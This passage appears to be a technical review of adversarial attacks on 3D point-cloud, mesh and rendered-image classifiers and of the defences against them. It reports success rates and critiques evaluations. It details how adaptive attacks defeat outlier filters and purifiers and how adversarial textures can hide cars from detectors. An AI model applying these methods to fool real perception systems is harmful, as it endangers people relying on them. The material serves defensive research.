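Invariance may also make a network more fragile in other ways. When Chowdhury and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each cloud, RIConv's accuracy fell to 43.7%, compared with 58.0% for PointMLP and 73.0% for Point Transformer. They attribute this to noise disturbing the local axes that RIConv builds from neighbouring points. Training with rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of each object raised RIConv's accuracy on noisy clouds to 82.3%. An attacker who is allowed to move points could try to exploit the same sensitivity, although random noise does not test this.

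### What invariance leaves open

A mathematical guarantee for a network doesn't cover the steps around it, and several of these, including scaling, can depend on pose. *MeshCNN Fundamentals* (2021) notes that normalising by the bounding box can make any network insensitive to size. But if the sides of the box are parallel to the coordinate axes, the box changes as the object turns. A flat square with sides of length 1 fits a box of width 1, but after a turn of 45 degrees the box is 1.41 wide, so normalisation shrinks the square by 29%. This wouldn't affect MeshCNN, which ignores size, but a network that uses distances between points would receive a smaller object. Scaling by the distance from the object's centre to its farthest point avoids the problem.

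Automatic alignment can fail too. A common method finds the direction in which the points spread most and turns the object until that direction lies along a fixed axis. A square table top spreads equally in two directions, so a tiny change can determine which one the method picks. Chowdhury and colleagues found that this kind of alignment made networks as sensitive to noise as built-in invariance did.

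Randomness can also make predictions vary. RIConv++'s range of four percentage points corresponds to 12 of 300 objects, whereas an exactly invariant network without randomness would have a range of zero. Random choices inside the network or rounding errors may cause this variation. An attacker can exploit it by submitting many rotated copies of an object, but if randomness is the cause, resubmitting the unrotated object would work as well.

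Because of rounding, rotating a mesh on a computer still changes the last digits of its coordinates, and therefore of MeshCNN's features. Two nearly equal edges could then swap places in the order in which MeshCNN's pooling collapses them, which would produce a different simplified mesh. Regular CAD models have many nearly equal edges, but whether this ever changes a prediction would have to be tested.

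### When the victim is an image network

Texture, lighting and viewpoint attacks target networks that classify images of a mesh. These networks never receive the mesh's coordinates, so the results are not evidence about PointNet or MeshCNN.

The attacker needs the derivative of the picture with respect to the scene, and a differentiable renderer supplies it. For a matte surface, a simple renderer computes the brightness of a pixel as

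a · max(0, n · l),

where a is how much light the surface reflects, n is its unit normal and l is the unit direction towards the light. With a = 0.8 and a light 60 degrees from the normal, the brightness is 0.4. Raising a by 0.01 adds 0.005, and moving the light one degree towards the normal adds about 0.012. Multiplying such derivatives by the network's gradient for each pixel, and summing over the pixels, gives the gradient for the paint or the light. A surface that faces away from the light gets no gradient in this model.

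An attacker who repaints a mesh can choose a colour for each triangle, which gives almost as much freedom as editing pixels. Changing the light or the camera, like rotating the object, adjusts only a few numbers. Gradients are also harder to compute for the camera, because moving it changes which triangle covers a pixel, and the pixel's colour can jump.

*MeshAdv* tested texture-only attacks on uniformly coloured meshes from seven classes, each with 72 combinations of camera and lighting. The attacked networks, DenseNet and Inception-v3, were trained on ImageNet photographs and classified every unaltered picture correctly. Each attack aimed at one of the other six classes. It penalised colour differences between neighbouring pixels and, as in a C&W attack, searched over the penalty's weight.

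| Network | Easiest target class | Average over targets | Hardest target class | Average colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 100% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 0.011 |
| Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.013 |

If colours run from 0 to 1, the average change is about three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image. These rates are for a fixed camera and fixed lighting, both known to the attacker. *MeshAdv* favours changing the shape, arguing that a pattern on an otherwise plain object is easier to notice and that a defence could rely on the unaltered shape.

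Later attacks aim to create textures that keep working when conditions change. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes several that paint cars to hide them from object detectors. DTA (2022) optimises a pattern for a Tesla Model 3 over random transformations, and RAUCA (2024) also models the surrounding conditions. Both attack networks that take camera images as input.

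Hull and colleagues count 15 works that attack texture but only two that attack lighting. They attribute the gap to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene. One of the two, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2019), describes the light from all directions as a weighted sum of smooth patterns and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The other, by Zeng and colleagues in the same year, adjusts individual point lights.

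A random viewpoint, like a random rotation, is often enough to fool a classifier. Hull and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues in which Inception-v3 recognised objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of the space of possible poses. ViewFool (2022) instead searches for a viewpoint from which an existing object is misclassified. It trains a neural radiance field on 100 images of each object. This network learns from photographs how an object looks from any direction, and because it is differentiable, the attack needs no mesh. In ViewFool's experiments, ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image network, was more robust to viewpoint changes than the convolutional network ResNet-50.

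## Defences and transfer to other models

A white-box success rate is measured by giving the attacked network exactly the points that the attacker optimised, so even a rate near 100% predicts little about a network that filters its input or about a different network. In their paper on the cage attack, Tang and colleagues report that Xiang and colleagues' C&W attack, which moves points, fooled PointNet on every cloud, but its success rate fell to 13.33% after a simple filter deleted outlying points. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, the same attack again always fooled PointNet, but only 1.4% of the resulting clouds fooled DGCNN.

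### Deleting points before classification

In Tang and colleagues' tests, simple random sampling (SRS) removes 500 of the 1,024 points, so each point has a 51% chance of being kept. If an attack relies on 30 moved points, about 15 of them therefore reach the network, although the attacker assumed that all 30 would.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) targets the assumption that a point can leave the surface and still count. For each point it computes d_i, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and keeps the point only if

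d_i < μ + α · σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the d_i. Suppose μ is 0.05, σ is 0.01 and α is 1.1, which gives a threshold of 0.061. A single point on a flat patch with neighbours 0.05 away can rise by about 0.035 before the filter deletes it. If the whole patch rises together, the distances inside it don't change, and the filter keeps those points however far they move.

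DUP-Net removes outliers and then adds points, and IF-Defense rebuilds the surface, so an attacker can't assume the classifier will receive their exact coordinates. The table gives untargeted success rates against PointNet on ModelNet40, reported by Tang and colleagues.

| Attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, moving points | 100% | 55.4% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 9.4% |
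| Iterated gradient steps | 99.7% | 81.8% | 63.5% | 21.5% | 15.8% |
| SI-Adv | 99.3% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GeoA³ | 100% | 73.2% | 48.0% | 56.7% | 13.7% |
| Cage attack | 100% | 85.2% | 67.6% | 52.0% | 25.2% |
| Mani-ADV | 93.8% | 93.5% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 81.4% |

The C&W attack is fragile because its adversarial clouds lie close to the class boundary, so removing a few of the points that moved farthest can return a cloud to its original class. The cage attack writes each point as a weighted average of the cage's corners, p_i = Σ λ_ij c_j, and moves only the corners. Nearby points have similar weights, so they move together and few become outliers.

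Mani-ADV, which stretches the surface through a flat parameter plane, survives the defences best but distorts the shape most visibly. Tang and colleagues set no common limit on distortion, so the ranking in the table partly reflects how much each attack changes the cloud. The order also depends on the network. On DGCNN, the C&W attack kept a success rate of 43.1% under SOR, higher than Mesh Attack (35.9%) or ε-ISO (32.7%).

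Some of the remaining "successes" are probably errors caused by the filter. In the compact-subspace paper, the C&W clouds made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 1.4% of the time without a defence and 11.5% of the time with SOR. SOR probably caused DGCNN to misclassify about a tenth of the clouds, since a filter that removes adversarial points is unlikely to have improved the attack. If the same happened on PointNet, little of the 13.3% was due to the attack.

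### Attacks that include the filter

Tang and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, so their results don't establish that outlier removal is a good defence. An attacker who knows about the outlier filter can run it inside the optimisation.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) applied an adaptive attack to DUP-Net in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. The upsampling network is differentiable, but the decision to delete a point is not, so they treat the deletions as a fixed mask within each iteration. The attack computes the d_i, deletes the outliers, runs the upsampler and classifier on the remaining points, and passes the gradient back to those points. It then recomputes the mask for the moved cloud. The filter deletes any point that moves too far, so the attack must find changes that survive it.

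The classifier was a PointNet trained on ModelNet40, and the filter used k = 2 and α = 1.1. The table gives accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The C&W attacks were targeted and the PGD attack was untargeted.

| Attack | PointNet | With upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| C&W on PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
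| C&W on PointNet and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| C&W on full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, per-coordinate limit 0.01 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | not given |

DUP-Net loses less than two percentage points of accuracy under the ordinary C&W attack, but all of its accuracy under the adaptive version. Its filter roughly doubles the size of the perturbation but doesn't stop the adaptive attack.

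PGD needed little information about the defence to succeed. With 1,024 points, a per-coordinate limit of 0.01 keeps the norm of the whole change below 0.56, which is smaller than the average norm for the C&W attack that failed. PGD had the easier task of causing any error, but it also spreads its changes over many points, which leaves few outliers to delete. DUP-Net's apparent robustness therefore came largely from testing it against an attack that produces outliers.

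Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, which learns to detect altered regions. Each local region predicts where the object's centre is, and the network ignores regions whose predictions are more than 0.08 from the true centre. The original evaluation attacked only the classification loss. The adaptive attack maximises

classification loss − β · error in the predicted centres,

so that the altered regions still pass the check. Another version does the opposite and only increases the centre errors, so that the network discards too many of its own features to classify the object.

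At a per-coordinate limit of 0.05, GvG-PointNet++'s accuracy was 5.4% under the original type of attack, 2.2% when the attack kept the centre errors small, and zero when it increased them. The abstract's claim of 100% success for the adaptive attacks holds only for some budgets. Accuracy stayed at or above 17.9% at a limit of 0.01 and never fell to zero under the L2 budgets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud* describes earlier defences as either too narrow or easy for adaptive attacks to bypass.

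### Adversarial training

Unlike a filter, adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. It usually trains the network on point clouds attacked with PGD, though the rotation pool applied it to an object's pose. This training makes it harder for a small permitted change to raise the loss enough to alter the prediction. However, the attacker has no separate filter to work around and can attack the retrained network directly.

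Sun and colleagues compared fixed pooling operations in adversarially trained PointNets. They tested the networks on clouds scaled to the range −1 to 1, using 200-step PGD attacks that could change each coordinate by at most 0.05.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |

The median did worst under PGD, even though it ignores a few extreme values. Evidently, ignoring stray points doesn't protect a classifier against an attack that moves many points slightly.

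The DeepSym paper attributes the weakness of point-cloud classifiers under attack to fixed pooling rules, which reduce about a thousand values per channel to one and can't adapt during training. DeepSym instead sorts the values in each channel, which keeps the network independent of the order of the points, and passes the sorted list through learned layers. With adversarial training on ModelNet40, a PointNet with DeepSym kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 18.5% for max pooling. It still misclassified more than half of the test set under attack.

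Adversarial training protects a network only against the kinds of change it covers. A network trained on small shifts in point coordinates can still misclassify an object that is tilted or missing 200 points.

### Prompts trained for robustness

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, defend a network that compares a point cloud's features with those of the class names and picks the closest match. They keep the network's weights fixed and train additional input vectors called prompts, ten for the cloud and three for the text. Three teachers guide the prompts: an image network that receives depth pictures of the object, a text encoder, and a stronger point-cloud network that receives the clean shape. Training uses a teacher's features for a cloud only if the correct class is among that teacher's top predictions.

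The introduction presents the method as an alternative to compute-intensive adversarial examples, but according to the supplement, the training data included point clouds attacked with PGD, so the method combines distillation with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40. "Perturb" appears to be Xiang and colleagues' C&W attack that moves points. AdvPC attacks a point cloud and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it together to make the adversarial cloud transfer better to other models.

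| Defence | Clean | PGD | Perturb | AdvPC, white-box | AdvPC, transferred from PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.99% | 63.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.64% |
| IF-Defense | 62.93% | 62.40% | 63.37% | 47.65% | 38.09% |
| Adversarial training | 89.95% | 88.01% | 68.15% | 32.62% | 29.34% |
| Prompt distillation | 90.52% | 89.14% | 80.79% | 39.99% | 26.42% |

Gu and colleagues' PGD settings were probably too restrictive to measure robustness, whereas a C&W attack normally has no fixed limit. The undefended network's accuracy of 63.82% under PGD and 0% under Perturb therefore doesn't show that PGD is a weaker method. Gu and colleagues give no budgets and say only that they used the default settings of the IF-Defense code. Even on the PointNet++ they used to generate transferred examples, their PGD attack only lowered accuracy from 92.06% to 89.79%. In Sun and colleagues' tests, PGD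 with a limit of only 0.01 cut an undefended PointNet's accuracy from 88.3% to 7.1%.

The 80.79% accuracy under the Perturb attack is suspiciously high. An attacker who can move points any distance should eventually fool almost any classifier, so probably either the optimisation stopped too early or the code imposed a limit.

The AdvPC results show more clearly that the white-box tests didn't find the worst case. Examples made on PointNet++ reduced the prompt-trained network's accuracy to 26.42%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 39.99%. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred examples instead. Gu and colleagues don't describe an adaptive attack, which might have come closer to the worst case.

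Comparing prompt distillation with the undefended network also overstates the defence's benefit. The undefended network is 70.99% accurate on clean clouds, so much of the gain under attack comes from better ordinary classification. Compared with adversarial training, which has nearly the same clean accuracy, prompt distillation improves accuracy by 12.64 percentage points under Perturb but only 1.13 under PGD.

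Averages over attacks can also overstate a defence, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. Ji (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, reports 83.45% average accuracy for a defence that combines earlier techniques with training on several kinds of adversarial point cloud. Prompt distillation averages 72.58% accuracy over eight white-box attacks, but only 39.99% under AdvPC, the most effective of the eight.

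### Purification with wavelets

Purification tries to remove an adversarial change before classification. *PWAVEP*, published in 2026, links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the x, y and z coordinates as signals on the resulting graph. A wavelet transform splits these signals into coarse and fine variation around each point. The method scores every point by how much the classifier's loss depends on its fine variation and by how unusual its spacing is. It deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points. For the next 9%, it sets the most influential fine component to zero and rebuilds the coordinates.

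Purification is based on the idea that attackers hide their changes in fine variation. When neighbouring points move in opposite directions, their movements nearly cancel, so the overall distribution of points changes less than when a whole region shifts. With purification, attackers can no longer assume that these fine changes will reach the classifier.

On ModelNet40, the five attacks the paper tests reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0–5.33%. Purification raised it to 66.49–83.77%, compared with 59.61–75.45% for SOR. The best ModelNet40 result for any network was 89.81%, so the 97% in the paper's introduction doesn't describe that dataset. Purification lowered accuracy on clean clouds by only about one percentage point.

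Purification often corrects the prediction without restoring the shape. For SI-Adv on PointNet, it reduced the Chamfer distance to the original cloud only from 5.84 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.37 × 10⁻⁴, but raised accuracy from zero to 75.50%. The attacked clouds may have been so close to the class boundary that a small disturbance moved them back across it. An attacker could respond by pushing the clouds further past the boundary, as the C&W attack does with a larger κ.

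The threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier, but the paper reports no attack through the purifier. The reported accuracies therefore measure robustness only to attackers who ignore the defence. Sun and colleagues' approach suggests that an attacker could hold the neighbour graph, the ranking of points and the chosen components fixed for one iteration. The rest of the purification would then be a linear operation on the coordinates, so gradients could pass through it. An attacker could also make smooth changes that avoid fine variation. HiT-ADV, which deforms whole regions, was the hardest of the five attacks to purify on PointNet.

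### Guarantees for a limited number of points

A certified defence proves that no permitted change can alter a prediction. PointGuard, a certified defence from 2021, classifies many small random subsets of the point cloud and takes a majority vote. The vote limits the influence of any one point because most subsets don't contain it.

For example, suppose each subset has 16 of 1,024 points and the attacker changes 10. About 85% of the possible subsets contain none of the changed points, so at most 15% of the votes can switch. If the correct class leads by more than 30 percentage points, the attacker can't overturn it, wherever the 10 points go. This ignores the error from sampling only some of the subsets. With 34 changed points, the average for the sparse attack SCP on PointNet, up to 42% of the votes can switch, so the lead has to exceed 84 percentage points for the same guarantee.

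The guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers, because it doesn't depend on how they choose their changes. But it holds only if the number of changed points is limited. PGD can move all 1,024 points slightly, in which case every subset contains changed points and the guarantee no longer applies.

### From one network to another

Few of the clouds that Xiang and colleagues made on PointNet also fooled PointNet++ or DGCNN, with success rates from 1.9% to 16.9%.

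The toy classifier shows why a minimal change transfers poorly. It compares the largest x with the largest y, and the C&W attack reaches the classifier's boundary by moving (1, 0) left and (0, 0.6) up by 0.2 each. A second classifier that compares the average x with the average y would still predict A, because the attack only changes these averages from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.43 and 0.37. If the attacker keeps moving the two points in the same directions, they reach the second classifier's boundary after moving each by 0.3 in total. This larger change fools both classifiers but has more than twice the squared L2 norm.

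The perturbation directions that fool a classifier differ between networks, so newer attacks look for directions that several networks share. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, compared the 200 most important points for different networks and found that these points cluster in similar places, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. Their attack, CFG, takes the features at a middle layer of the surrogate network and weights each by its gradient, which measures the feature's influence on the decision. It then moves points to suppress the influential features, using a loss that also includes terms for misclassification and the Chamfer distance.

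MAT-Adv attacks a shape through its medial axis, a skeleton made of the centres of the largest balls that fit inside the shape. The compact-subspace attack, CoSA, uses an autoencoder to compress each cloud to 384 numbers, then approximates these as a combination of five prototypes, or typical examples, of the object's class. It changes the prototypes along three directions and decodes the result into a new cloud.

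The table gives the compact-subspace paper's success rates on ModelNet40 for untargeted attacks made on PointNet, with per-coordinate limits of 0.18 and 0.45. PCT is a transformer, and PointMamba processes the points as a sequence.

| Attack | PointNet, 0.18 | DGCNN, 0.18 | DGCNN, 0.45 | PCT, 0.18 | PCT, 0.45 | PointMamba, 0.18 | PointMamba, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, moving points | 100% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
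| AdvPC | 100% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 16.3% | 16.2% | 29.0% | 28.9% |
| MAT-Adv | 91.7% | 30.2% | 36.8% | 28.7% | 35.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% |
| CFG | 90.4% | 39.3% | 49.3% | 30.4% | 48.6% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| CoSA | 97.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 62.7% | 65.6% |

White-box success predicts transfer poorly here. The C&W attack and AdvPC both reach a 100% success rate on PointNet but transfer less well than the three attacks with lower success rates on that model.

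Most of CoSA's advantage comes from the prototypes. On DGCNN at the smaller limit, the attack succeeded 27.4% of the time with neither restriction, 32.2% with only the three directions, 52.3% with only the prototypes and 55.1% with both. Limiting the number of directions wouldn't constrain the attack much if it chooses new ones for every cloud, because the change to a single cloud's 384 numbers is one vector, which needs only one direction.

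Some of CoSA's success may also come from reconstruction errors. The autoencoder alone produces an average Chamfer distance of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than a third of the attack's total of 17.5 × 10⁻⁴. The paper doesn't report how often the other networks misclassify reconstructed but unattacked clouds, a control that would separate the effect of reconstruction from that of the attack.

An attack's transfer rate also depends on the surrogate model. At the smaller limit, CFG examples made on DGCNN fooled PointMamba 70.9% of the time, while those made on PointMamba fooled DGCNN only 12.5% of the time.

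Tang and colleagues found similarly uneven transfer in their cage paper. Cage attacks made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 68.6% of the time and PointMLP 20.5%. For Mesh Attack, the rates were 74.0% on PointNet++ and 5.8% on PointMLP. These figures can't be ranked against CoSA's because the cage paper sets no common budget. Xiang and colleagues' attack, a baseline in both papers, transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 16.9% of the time in the cage paper but 1.4% in the CoSA paper. The lower figure is less than DGCNN's usual error on clean clouds, so the CoSA evaluation probably excluded objects that DGCNN already misclassified, while the cage evaluation may not have.

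### The price of a larger budget

A larger budget lets the attacker move the cloud well past the surrogate's boundary, which makes it more likely to cross another network's boundary too. This helps only if the attack uses the extra budget. When the limit rises from 0.18 to 0.45, CFG's transfer rate increases by 10 percentage points on DGCNN and 18 on PCT, but the C&W attack's rates barely change because its distance penalty keeps the points well within either limit.

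These limits are generous. On a cloud scaled to the unit sphere, a limit of 0.18 per coordinate allows a point to move up to 0.31 of the sphere's radius, and a limit of 0.45 allows up to 0.78. Points that move this far can detach from the object or distort a recognisable part.

The attacks that transfer make larger changes. In the compact-subspace paper, CoSA's average L2 distance was 25 times that of the C&W attack, and CFG's was 34 times. Increasing CoSA's penalty on distortion gradually reduced transfer but left success on PointNet about the same. The size of the change doesn't fully determine transfer, though, since CoSA transfers better than CFG with about half the Chamfer distance. The paper shows pictures of the altered clouds but doesn't test whether people notice the changes.

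Large, coordinated changes are also harder to filter out. CoSA examples made on PointNet with a limit of 0.18 fooled DGCNN 55.1% of the time without a defence and 55.2% with SOR. Adversarial training of DGCNN reduced the success rate to 30.1%.

The same paper lists 23.5% for CoSA and 5.0% for the C&W attack as white-box success rates on an adversarially trained PointNet. The C&W figure is implausibly low for an attack that can compute the defended network's gradients and move points almost freely. The experimenters probably generated the adversarial clouds using the original PointNet. If so, these rates measure transfer to the defended network, and an attack using the defended network's own weights could succeed far more often.
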